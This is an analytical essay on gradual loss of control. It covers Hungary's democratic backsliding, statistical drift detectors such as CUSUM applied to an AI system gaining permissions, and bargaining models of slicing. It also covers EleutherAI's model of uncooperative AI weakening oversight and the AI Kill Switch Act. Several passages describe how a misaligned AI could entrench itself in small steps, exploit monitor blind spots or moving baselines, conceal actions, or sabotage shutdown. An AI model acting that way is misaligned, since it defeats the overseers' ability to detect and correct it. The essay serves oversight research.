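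The timing also suggests that open seizure provoked people in a way that gradual control had not. Decades of subsidies, arrears and interfering Residents had mostly produced complaints from the court. The annexation and the harsh tax settlement that soon followed affected landholders, peasants and soldiers' families within about a year. Sepoys in other provinces mutinied too, so events in Awadh cannot fully explain the rebellion. But the Company might have controlled Awadh for much longer if it had left the king on his throne.

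## Hungary after 2010 and the European Union's safeguards

Leaders who want to escape democratic control now rarely seize power openly. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) compares the main ways armies and governments have undermined democracies since 1950. In the 1990s, elected leaders in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti suspended the constitution to take more power all at once. Between 2000 and 2013, this happened in only one democracy, Niger. Military coups against democracies also became much rarer than in the 1960s. *Executive aggrandizement* has become more common. This is when an elected leader legally weakens the checks on the executive one at a time, often with each change approved by a parliamentary vote or a referendum. Stokes (2026) counts more than 20 countries where elected presidents and prime ministers have attacked public institutions in the past quarter-century.

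Safeguards against coups are part of the reason. Donors now tend to cut off aid after an illegal overthrow, and Bermeo cites strong evidence that this has reduced the number of coups. Election observers have made cheating on polling day riskier. Much of the manipulation now happens months earlier, though researchers disagree about how much observers contributed to this shift.

Bermeo also thinks gradual methods provoke less resistance. Few people will march over who sits on an electoral commission, and a government can portray the judges and journalists who object as special interests. A slow slide often lacks "the bright spark that ignites an effective call to action". But Bermeo expects such a slide to be easier to reverse than a coup, because some elections, institutions and civic groups survive it. Hungary is a good test of both claims.

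### What Fidesz changed

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution without any other party's votes. Its main steps were these:

- **Constitution.** Fidesz halved the number of parliamentary seats almost immediately, then adopted a new constitution in 2011, along with thousands of pages of new laws.
- **Courts.** In 2011 it lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out senior judges. The EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful in 2012. A year later the government lifted the age limit so that five Constitutional Court judges it liked could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).
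- **Electoral law.** It redrew every district and changed the formula for sharing out seats, in ways that favoured the largest party.
- **Media and civic groups.** It restricted both, as Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* describes. In 2023 it added a Sovereignty Protection Office, which critics saw as a tool for intimidating them.
- **Two-thirds laws.** It put many rules into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, so that Fidesz could lose an election and still block their repeal with a third of the seats.

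Nearly all of this went through parliament in the normal way. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* calls the method a "constitutional coup", in which the government never does anything formally illegal but still overturns the old constitutional order.

### Pieces from other democracies

Scheppele, who studies constitutional law at Princeton, argues that critics found Fidesz's changes hard to attack because most of them already existed in some respectable democracy. Hungary's new electoral districts, for example, varied in size by up to 25 percent. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommends no more than 10 percent. But German law also allows 25 percent, so the Hungarian government could cite it in defense of its own rule.

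The rule on district sizes does little harm in Germany. Half the members of the German parliament come from party lists, and those seats are allocated in a way that restores proportionality, so it hardly matters if some districts are too small. Hungary copied the rule but combined it with "winner compensation", an Italian device that gives the winning side extra credit when the list seats are shared out. Each part had a precedent, but together they produced one of the least proportional electoral systems in Europe.

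Scheppele's earlier article *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013) also addresses this. A checklist tests each institution separately, so a government can pass every item even when the institutions together no longer restrain it. An AI regulator that approves each deployment on its own merits could similarly miss the combined effect of the deployments.

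However, every country's constitution is a unique combination of rules, so novelty alone proves nothing. The combination should be judged by its effects, above all by whether the opposition can still win. In *The Rule of Law Writ Large*, a chapter finished in November 2023, Scheppele wrote that Fidesz would "almost surely never allow itself to lose an election".

### Why Article 7 produced no sanction

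The EU already had a procedure, Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, for a member state that stopped respecting democracy. It has a warning stage and a sanctions stage. The European Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states can propose a warning. Four-fifths of the member states must then agree that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values. For sanctions, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. Only then can the member states suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote.

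The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in 2018, eight years after Fidesz won its two-thirds majority. It cited corruption and threats to the courts, media freedom and minority rights. The Commission had begun one against Poland in 2017. According to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), these are the only two cases so far, and neither reached sanctions. The Hungarian case did not get through the warning stage. Ministers from the member states held regular hearings where Orbán's government could defend itself, but according to Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt*, they never voted because fewer than the required four-fifths would have agreed. For most of this period, Hungary and Poland could also have vetoed sanctions against each other.

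Hungary's democratic decline was visible. Freedom House, which rates democracies, downgraded the country in 2015 and again in 2020. In 2020 the research project V-Dem classified it as an "electoral autocracy", the first EU member it no longer considered a democracy. But Article 7 set no measurable threshold, and the decision needed more agreement than anyone could assemble. Bermeo argues that such decisions are generally hard because democracies routinely change their electoral and media laws, bad motives are difficult to prove, and foreign pressure on an elected government looks like an attack on the country's sovereignty.

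Scheppele calls Article 7 a "dead letter". It is also unclear what sanctions would have achieved, since suspending Hungary's vote in the EU would not have reinstated any Hungarian judges.

### Money with conditions

The EU had more leverage through its funding. Its conditionality regulation lets it withhold funds from a member state when failings in the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. The decision needs only a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so a single allied government can't block it.

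In December 2022 the EU used this rule to suspend €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which support poorer regions. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro* (2026) lists the reasons as weak anti-corruption rules, conflicts of interest and irregularities in public procurement. Under separate rules, Hungary's money from the post-pandemic recovery fund depended on agreed reforms. Népszava points out that Article 7 had no such specific conditions, which made it a purely political process.

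The results before 2026 were mixed. In 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had made enough reforms to receive about $12.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). In the same year Fidesz set up the Sovereignty Protection Office. Orbán's government could apparently satisfy some conditions, collect much of the money and keep entrenching itself in other areas. It went without the rest of the money for more than three years.

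### Why voters may let it happen

Fidesz also won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022. The tilted rules helped, but *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) presents a model in which voters can see exactly what the government is doing and still fail to stop it. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the details.

In the model, the voters act as one person and policy is a point on a line. The voters want policy 0, and the incumbent wants policy β, which is between 0 and 1. Before each election a challenger appears. With probability γ the challenger wants the same policy as the voters, and otherwise the challenger is an extremist who wants −1. The voters' loss is the square of the distance between the policy they get and the policy they want. They value democracy only because it lets them choose a better leader later.

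The incumbent has a probability φ of staying in office even after losing the voters' support. φ starts at 0 and never falls while the same incumbent is in office. Each time the incumbent tilts the rules, φ moves to a random value between its current level and 1.

Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. The voters' loss is 0.3² = 0.09 per term under the incumbent and would be 1 under an extremist. If today's challenger is an extremist, replacing the incumbent to protect future elections immediately adds 0.91 to the voters' loss. Keeping the power to replace this incumbent is worth only 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 at the next election, because a good challenger will probably not appear. These gains add up slowly over later elections, so the voters may sensibly keep the incumbent even as they see φ rise.

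Luo and Przeworski call this route "populism". In their other route, "polarization", voters dislike the incumbent so much that they will oppose him whoever the challenger is, so he can stay in office only by tilting the rules. Democracy is safe from both when voters find the opposing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

This supports the idea that a clearer alarm may not help, since the voters in the populism case already know what is happening. But the model leaves out courts, foreign money and disagreement among voters, and it assumes that voters understand the incumbent's aims. Grillo and colleagues also describe a model by Chiopris and others in which voters cannot tell a secret autocrat from a leader who merely wants strong policies. In one outcome, both kinds propose the largest institutional reform that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the proposal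 which kind they have.

### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026, Fidesz lost to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Orbán's former ally Péter Magyar. Tisza won a two-thirds majority in the 199-seat parliament, and Orbán left office after 16 years.

Scheppele's prediction was therefore wrong. The political scientist Javier Corrales argues in *Prof. Corrales* (European Center for Populism Studies) that leaders of this kind usually keep holding elections, and that the opposition can win even when the rules are badly skewed. Luo and Przeworski's model may explain the timing. Hungary's economy had stagnated for years, which made keeping Orbán in office worse for voters, and Magyar may have been easier for conservative voters to accept than earlier challengers. Nobody has tested this explanation.

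But Scheppele was right about how hard it would be to govern after a narrow victory. Before the 2022 election, Hungarian legal scholars asked for ideas on how a new government could restore democracy with only a simple majority, and found no easy answer. Tisza's two-thirds majority removed that problem. With a smaller one, Magyar might not have been able to change much. An electoral system that exaggerates the winner's lead probably helped Tisza reach two-thirds, so Fidesz may have made its own laws easier to repeal.

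The new government quickly closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, suspended the public broadcaster's news service and applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. A constitutional amendment in June limited prime ministers to eight years in office. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that the limit applies retroactively and keeps Orbán from returning to the post.

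Parliament passed a second amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment provided for the removal of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 and who had refused to resign. Pro TV Chișinău's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that it also reduced the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto.

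The EU money came with a detailed list of reforms. In May, Magyar and the Commission agreed on a plan to release €16.4 billion. To qualify, parliament changed more than 100 laws, according to Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария* (2026). By late November, the money stood as follows:

| Amount | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | Recovery fund | The Commission found 126 of 127 conditions fully met on 20 November; member states still had to approve payment |
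| €4.2 billion | Cohesion funds | The Commission backed its release in September |
| €2.2 billion | Cohesion funds | Still blocked |

The last €2.2 billion depends on changes that have been harder to make. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* lists the outstanding problems as the asylum system, academic freedom and the child-protection law, which restricts material about homosexuality and gender transition. As of September, the government had not repealed that law or said it would.

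Removing Fidesz appointees properly has also been difficult. Human Rights Watch objected that the government gave the public only five days to comment on the July amendment. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which would end the term of the court's president, and Human Rights Watch compared this to what Fidesz did in 2011. The government could have tried to impeach Sulyok instead, but the Constitutional Court would have heard the case, and the government wanted to replace its president too. András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Orbán's government cut short, thinks Magyar's approach is justified if it leads to a new constitutional order. That seems a reasonable defence, but a future government with two-thirds of the seats could use the same method for worse ends.

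Article 7 proceedings have lagged behind political events in both Poland and Hungary. The EU closed the Polish case in 2024, after voters had replaced the government. The European Parliament was still considering the Hungarian case in the autumn of 2026, and LB.ua reports that closing it would require a two-thirds majority in the Parliament.

### What the election and the money achieved

The election succeeded where Article 7 failed largely because it was already scheduled. Hungarians could vote without anyone first having to prove that Hungary had breached EU values or persuade 26 other governments to act. But Fidesz had spent 16 years changing the conditions of the vote, and it won three elections under its own rules before it lost.

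The effect of the money is harder to judge. Withholding it did not bring Orbán's government into line, but Magyar campaigned on getting it released, which gave voters a practical reason to change the government. Nobody can say how many votes that won, because corruption and the weak economy also hurt Fidesz. The money clearly sped up reform after the election. *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR* (Ion, 2026) reports that Hungary submitted its claim for the recovery funds on 30 September, the last day allowed.

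Other countries offer some support for optimism. *Debate: Why Democracies Survive* finds that from 1920 to 2019, democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down, and that economic development helped sustain them. But winning an election isn't always enough. In late 2015, Bermeo was encouraged by the Venezuelan opposition's new supermajority in the legislature, but President Nicolás Maduro kept control of the executive and the courts and sidelined the legislature within two years.

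The comparison with AI is weakest on what happens after the incumbent is removed. When Orbán left, Hungary had another party ready to govern, its ministries, schools and hospitals kept running, and replacing him even brought in money. An organisation with little fallback capacity has no such replacement for its AI system, so a scheduled test of whether the organisation can manage without the system would be more demanding than an election.

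Hungary's government also still depended on officials to count the votes and hand over power, and they did. If an AI system did much of that work, the vote would depend on the same cooperation it was meant to secure. Elections every four years may be frequent enough to check a government that works through legislation, but developers can replace an AI model several times in that period.

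## Detecting a slow drift: a worked example and a 2026 model

In Awadh and Hungary, the people losing control could see what was happening. A gradual change in how an institution uses AI may be harder to see, because a slight upward trend looks much like ordinary variation. Factories have the same problem with machines that slowly drift out of adjustment, and statisticians have worked out how long different kinds of alarm take to detect the drift.

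### An alarm on single steps

Suppose a government department gives its AI system new permissions every month, such as access to a database or authority to approve small payments. The department normally grants about 50 a month, with a standard deviation of 5, so roughly 95 percent of months fall between 40 and 60. An auditor wants to know if the rate goes up.

The standard tool is a *three-sigma control chart*, or Shewhart chart. The auditor plots each month's figure and investigates any more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 35 or above 65. If nothing has changed, random variation causes a false alarm about once every 370 months, or 31 years.

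Now suppose the department starts granting 52.5 permissions a month on average, a rise of half a standard deviation. A month above 65 is still very unlikely, so the chart takes 155 months on average to raise an alarm. After those 13 years or so, the AI has about 390 more permissions than it would have had at the old rate. The chart is slow because it uses only the latest figure, so ten slightly high months in a row count for no more than one. Engineers can add rules about runs of high figures, but these produce many more false alarms.

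### An alarm that adds up

A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, is the best-known cumulative detector. Each month the auditor updates a running score:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is how far the month's figure is above normal, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score starts at zero and cannot go below it. The alarm goes off when the score passes a limit, h. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a month with 60 permissions adds 1.5 to the score and a month with 50 subtracts 0.5. A second score tracks falls below normal in the same way.

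The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* tests both charts on 15 simulated figures with the same average and standard deviation as the department's. After the seventh figure, the true average rises to about 56.5. None of the 15 figures crosses the three-sigma limits, and the highest comes before the rise. The CUSUM score is 0.1 at the seventh figure, then climbs to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 and, at the twelfth figure, 5.9, which sets off the alarm.

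The table gives average delays from the same chapter, except for the row for a quarter of a standard deviation, which comes from JMP, a maker of statistics software. The last two columns show each delay multiplied by the monthly rise.

| Rise in the monthly rate | Months to alarm, three-sigma | Months to alarm, CUSUM | Extra permissions by then, three-sigma | Extra permissions by then, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
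| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | – | – |
| 1.25 (¼ standard deviation) | 281 | 139 | 351 | 174 |
| 2.5 (½) | 155 | 38 | 388 | 95 |
| 5 (1) | 44 | 10 | 219 | 52 |
| 15 (3) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 30 | 39 |

CUSUM detects a rise of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, and with fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster at detecting a large jump, so engineers often run both. Even with CUSUM, the AI gets the most extra permissions when the rate rises least.

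The allowance comes from a method of testing data as they arrive. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, derives it from the ratio between how probable each figure x would be if the average had risen by δ and how probable it would be if the average had stayed at μ. For bell-shaped data, the logarithm of that ratio is proportional to x − μ − δ/2. A figure therefore counts as evidence of a rise only if it is closer to the raised average than to the normal one, and the allowance is half the rise the auditor wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a rise of that size faster on average.

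CUSUM also has to accumulate its score over a long period. If the auditor resets the score every few months, when a new model comes out, a process that takes 38 months to show up will rarely set off the alarm. Starting each new score at h/2 instead of zero helps somewhat by cutting the average delay for a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 months to 6.4, though false alarms then come every 430 months instead of every 465.

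### Steps below the allowance

The chart is optimal only for the size of rise that the auditor chose in advance. If the department grants exactly 52 permissions every month, y is always 0.4. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the score is still zero after ten years, when the AI has 240 extra permissions. Real figures vary, and a run of high months will eventually push the score over the limit, which is why the chart does detect a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, though only after 139 months.

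The auditor could choose a smaller allowance, but then the limit has to be higher to keep false alarms rare, and the chart reacts more slowly to large rises. Setting the allowance to zero doesn't work, because random variation adds up too. After 100 normal months, a plain running total would typically be about 50 permissions away from where it should be.

For some purposes it's better to ignore the monthly rate and measure how much the AI already controls. In the earlier example of a ministry that hands over 8 percent of its decisions each year, a fixed limit of 30 percent on the total would force a review in the fourth year. This needs no statistics, though someone has to pick the limit and resist pressure to raise it.

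### A baseline that moves

CUSUM assumes that the auditor knows the normal average. In practice, people often estimate it from recent data, with good reason. For example, a department that has doubled its staff will grant more permissions, and an auditor who still uses the old average will get an alarm almost every month.

But suppose the monthly rate rises steadily by a quarter of a permission, or 0.05 standard deviations, each month. After ten years it has risen from 50 to 80. Without random variation, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 50 raises an alarm in month 24, when the rate is 56, and the three-sigma chart does so in month 61.

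If the auditor instead compares each month with the average of the previous twelve, neither chart ever raises an alarm. That average is always 6.5 months out of date, so the current figure is never more than 6.5 × 0.05 = 0.325 standard deviations above it. This gap stays below the allowance however high the rate goes. With these settings, a rate that rises by as much as 0.9 standard deviations a year would go unnoticed indefinitely.

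Each high month raises the baseline against which the auditor judges the next, which is a formal version of normalization. OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 may be an example of the same process without an explicit calculation.

### When removal always costs too much

Even with a perfect detector, the department must still decide whether to remove the AI system. In this invented example, officials review the system once a year. They estimate the total harm it will do if they keep it in its present role, and compare this with what they would lose by removing it, including its benefits.

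| Year | Estimated harm of keeping it (£ million) | Cost of removing it (£ million) | Net loss from removal (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 105 | 25 |
| 6 | 110 | 140 | 30 |

Both figures rise as the system takes on more work and the people who used to do that work leave. Every year the officials correctly conclude from their estimates that removal would cost more than it saves. An alarm set at £50 million of estimated harm would go off in year 4, but the officials would still keep the system because removal would then cost £75 million. A more sensitive alarm would go off earlier, with the same result.

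The officials' mistake in year 1 is to assume that the system's role will stay the same. If they had known that the estimate would reach £110 million, they would have paid £15 million to remove the system. Awadh's temporary brigade became harder to do without in much the same way.

The result depends on the cost of removal staying higher than the harm. If harm grows faster than that cost, removal will eventually look worthwhile, perhaps before it is too late. The department can also hold the cost down by paying to keep some fallback capacity. If it kept the cost at £30 million from year 2, removal would be worthwhile in year 3. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, provides some real costs to compare with these invented ones.

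### Giving way in slices

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analyses what happens when, unlike in the department's example, somebody is trying to gain power. Two states, here called A and B, divide a territory. In each period A proposes a new division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory permanently. Land makes a state stronger, so A's chance of winning depends on the share of land it held in the previous period. In the simplest version its chance equals that share, so half the land gives it a 50 percent chance.

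Suppose B values the whole territory at 1 per period and values each period at 90 percent of the one before. Owning all of it forever is then worth 10 to B. A war reduces B's payoff by 1, and each state starts with half the territory.

- If B fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of getting 10 and pays 1 for the war. That is worth 4.
- If B lets A take one percentage point, it enjoys 0.49 this period and can still fight in the next one. Fighting then would be worth 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 from today's point of view. The total is again 4.

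B therefore gains nothing by fighting over one percentage point, and gives it up. In the next period it faces the same choice from a slightly weaker position and gives up another. After 40 periods it has a tenth of the territory, and fighting is worth nothing to it. In general, A can take c(1 − δ)² each period, where c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight B puts on the next period.

Like the voters in Luo and Przeworski's model, B looks ahead. It knows exactly where its concessions lead, and it resists more because land brings power. If land had no effect on strength, A could take ten percentage points at once but would then have to stop. Because land does affect strength, B will give up only one point at a time, and A keeps demanding more.

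How far A gets depends on how strongly land affects the chance of victory. If each percentage point of land raises A's chance by only half a point, A's demands stop when it has 70 percent of the territory. If each point of land raises A's chance by more than a point, a modest lead tends to grow until the weaker state is gone or nearly gone. For AI, this suggests asking whether each gain in influence makes the next one much easier, as in a disempowerment spiral.

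War breaks out in the model when A cannot take land in small enough pieces. Some land, such as the far bank of a river or the Golan Heights, is worth far more than its size suggests, and B may fight rather than give it up. A would like to promise not to exploit the advantage this land would bring, but B has no reason to believe the promise. Powell (2006) finds the same basic commitment problem behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. By analogy, people might refuse to hand an AI system one obviously decisive power, yet hand over similar power in a hundred small parts.

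The analogy has weak points. Both states know the odds and know they are bargaining, whereas a department renewing a software contract does not think of it as a concession. Switching off an AI system early is also much safer than a war between equals. If B's cost of war falls from 1 to 0.1, the slice shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point, so slicing is very slow when removal does little harm.

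### A hundred chances of being caught

However, a misaligned AI that takes control in many small steps gives people many chances to catch it. If monitors have a 2 percent chance of catching each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of catching at least one of 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 200 steps it is 98 percent. A coup might be riskier for the AI when it happens, but the AI would have to escape notice far fewer times.

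A hidden AI has a reason to avoid breaking rules at all, because a plan that depends on a long run of luck is a poor one.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on each step being caught or missed independently of the others. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the monitors have a blind spot covering every step of this kind, and that otherwise they catch 4 percent of steps. The average chance of catching a given step is still 2 percent, but the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls to 49 percent, and further steps can never raise it above 50 percent. Such blind spots are plausible when the same monitoring software, or the same AI model, checks every step.

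Detecting a step also doesn't stop the AI unless someone responds effectively. If only one detection in ten brings an effective response, the chance of stopping the AI within 100 steps is about 18 percent. A single small violation usually has an innocent explanation, and the people who find it may just fix it and move on. If removal is practical only during the first 20 steps, even independent monitors with a guaranteed response have only a 33 percent chance of acting in time.

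The objection is strongest against paced entrenchment that breaks rules, particularly where several different monitors are at work and someone records minor incidents. It is weak against drift, where there is no violation to catch and the chance of detection at each step is close to zero.

### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

These calculations assume that the quality of monitoring is fixed. But AI systems increasingly help build both their successors and the tools for monitoring them, so the quality of monitoring may depend on how many AI systems cooperate. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of this dependence in 2026, written mainly by David Johnston.

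The model covers the labour that goes into developing new AI and divides the AI labour into two pools. *Cooperative* labour helps to keep future systems open to oversight and correction. *Uncooperative* labour is behaviour that a mature later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. The model sorts labour by task, so one AI system can contribute to both pools. Human developers start out contributing five times as much labour as AI, but their contribution stays constant while AI labour grows, so their share of the total shrinks.

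Humans and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, through oversights or because they don't understand what they are building. EleutherAI calls this *leakage* and estimates that it accounts for about 6 percent of what humans and cooperative AI produce. There is no leakage in the other direction, and uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. In the central case, it does so exactly as well as cooperative labour.

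Monitoring counteracts this. The model tracks problems that developers have documented but not fixed (b), problems they have fixed (s), and everything that lets misbehaviour go unnoticed (e). The *observed* share of misbehaviour, (b + s)/(b + s + e), starts at 50 percent, and the *fixed* share, s/(b + s + e), starts at about 28 percent. Only fixing problems reduces the uncooperative pool. Uncooperative labour adds to e, and so does growth, because larger and more autonomous systems are harder to check.

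With no change in policy, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent and settles there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

With the central values, the uncooperative share rises partly because human labour becomes negligible and partly because monitoring weakens. At the start, about 5 percent of new AI labour is uncooperative, which matches the existing share and keeps it stable. If human labour became negligible and nothing else changed, the figure would be 8 percent. Humans leak at the same rate as cooperative AI, but while they do most of the work, uncooperative AI adds little to the total by reproducing itself. If the fixed share stayed at 28 percent, the uncooperative share would then level off at around 16 percent. The rest of the rise comes from weaker monitoring. As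 the uncooperative pool grows, evasion increases and there is less cooperative labour to build monitors, so the fixed share falls to about 19 percent.

### When failure comes and what monitors would see

In the central case, AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year, but nothing special happens at that point. The uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after parity and 20 percent more than five years after parity. EleutherAI concludes that there is no single handover that people could prepare for and then relax after.

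Other plausible values often give faster results. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different values for the most uncertain quantities, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of runs. Among the runs that ended above 20 percent, the median run crossed 20 percent about 1.4 years after parity, and the fastest quarter did so within five months. These dates assume that AI labour keeps doubling about every five months, and they would come sooner if it grew faster.

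Developers would see only part of this. In the model, today's observed rate of misbehaviour is about 2.5 percent, half the true share of 5 percent. By the time the true share has grown fivefold, to 25 percent, the observed rate has grown a little over threefold, to about 8 percent.

That is still a visible rise, and it counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument, in which the signs disappear altogether. Evasion takes time to develop, and the systems developing it misbehave in the meantime. EleutherAI tested a simple alarm that goes off if observed misbehaviour at parity is above today's level. If it goes off, the chance of a good outcome falls from 35 to 29 percent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 60 percent. When AI labour reaches five times human labour, the same test separates the runs better, with a 22 percent chance of a good outcome if the alarm goes off and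 79 percent if it doesn't.

However, low observed misbehaviour doesn't show that a path is safe, because for every safe path in the sample there was an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's indefinitely. High observed misbehaviour is more informative, since if 20 percent is observed, the true figure is at least 20 percent.

EleutherAI also compared a sudden change with a gradual one. In its version of AI 2027, leakage jumps to 90 percent when Agent-4 arrives. This produces a visible hump in observed misbehaviour, because the new systems have not yet had time to weaken the monitoring. In a second run, uncooperative labour reaches the same near-total dominance smoothly, with no obvious warning. But that run starts with almost 40 percent of AI labour already uncooperative and monitoring that detects only 7 percent of it. EleutherAI includes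 the run as an illustration and considers monitoring that poor implausible.

### How far to trust the 25 percent

The central result is sensitive to guessed inputs. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, warns that small changes can tip the central path into full takeover. Other changes make it safe. Halving leakage or roughly tripling the investment in monitoring would keep the uncooperative share below 10 percent. Fixing known problems six times as fast would too, but even extremely fast fixing can't get the share below about 8 percent, because developers can fix only problems they have observed.

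The most important assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. Very little does today, but EleutherAI makes the assumption because it expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent, and the future would look fairly comfortable rather than high-risk. The 25 percent is therefore better read as the result of a stated scenario than as a forecast.

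Several other inputs have weak support. The starting rate of observed misbehaviour comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its products and Google DeepMind's simulated tests, neither of which measures real AI development. The 50 percent observed share is a middle value from experiments in which monitors caught about 30 to 90 percent of hidden side tasks. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, and says it has no strong reason for choosing two. It also holds leakage constant, although more capable systems with broader goals might leak more.

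Developers could improve one of these inputs fairly soon by keeping old models and retesting them with new audits to estimate how much the original audits missed. EleutherAI found that newer audits in Anthropic's published reports tend to give the same models worse scores, as the 2026 model predicts. Retesting also helps with the moving baseline, since an old model stays the same while the tests improve.

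The model is also limited in the kinds of failure it can represent. It counts misbehaviour by task, so an AI that behaves well in thousands of tasks but misbehaves in one important one would barely affect the total. It assumes monitors never flag cooperative work by mistake, so it leaves out false alarms, a drawback of sensitive detectors. It also becomes unreliable once the uncooperative pool is large, because the AIs in it might then fight back or people might put far more effort into safety.

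The model also leaves out the difficulty of removing a system. Its developers fix documented problems at a constant rate, however much they depend on the systems involved. That rate is estimated from how quickly known misbehaviour declined in Anthropic's models. In the invented department, growing dependence made officials less willing to act each year. If it had a similar effect on developers, the results could be much worse, since EleutherAI finds that a fix rate below its central estimate leads to full takeover.

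## The AI Kill Switch Act and other laws that wait for an incident

A law that lets a government shut down an AI system usually has to define the event that justifies a shutdown, so that companies know when they have something to report and courts can tell whether officials have overreached. A death or a disabled monitor is much easier to define than growing dependence on a supplier.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A situation can develop over years, so this definition could cover slow entrenchment. But a reporting deadline would then be hard to enforce, because nobody could say on which day the reporting period began.

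The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) avoids this problem by listing specific incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The sponsors cited OpenAI's models breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, although Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft predates the disclosure of that breach.

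The bill has not become law. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

### Which companies and systems it covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system or a product built on one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Companies that provide AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

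These limits spare small firms, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much others depend on it. The bill would not cover a company that runs the benefits systems of a dozen states for $300 million a year, though it would probably still cover the developer of the underlying model.

The bill also seems to exclude AI that a company uses only in-house, because it covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties. In AI 2027, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 while Agent-4 is doing research inside OpenBrain, so the bill might not have given anyone the power to overrule that vote.

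### What counts as a covered incident

The bill defines a "covered incident" as any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
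- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill gives four examples of loss of control. An AI system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

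Only the rule about deaths and economic damage requires harm. The others could apply very early. If a system hides a single command from a monitor during ordinary work, that could count as concealment.

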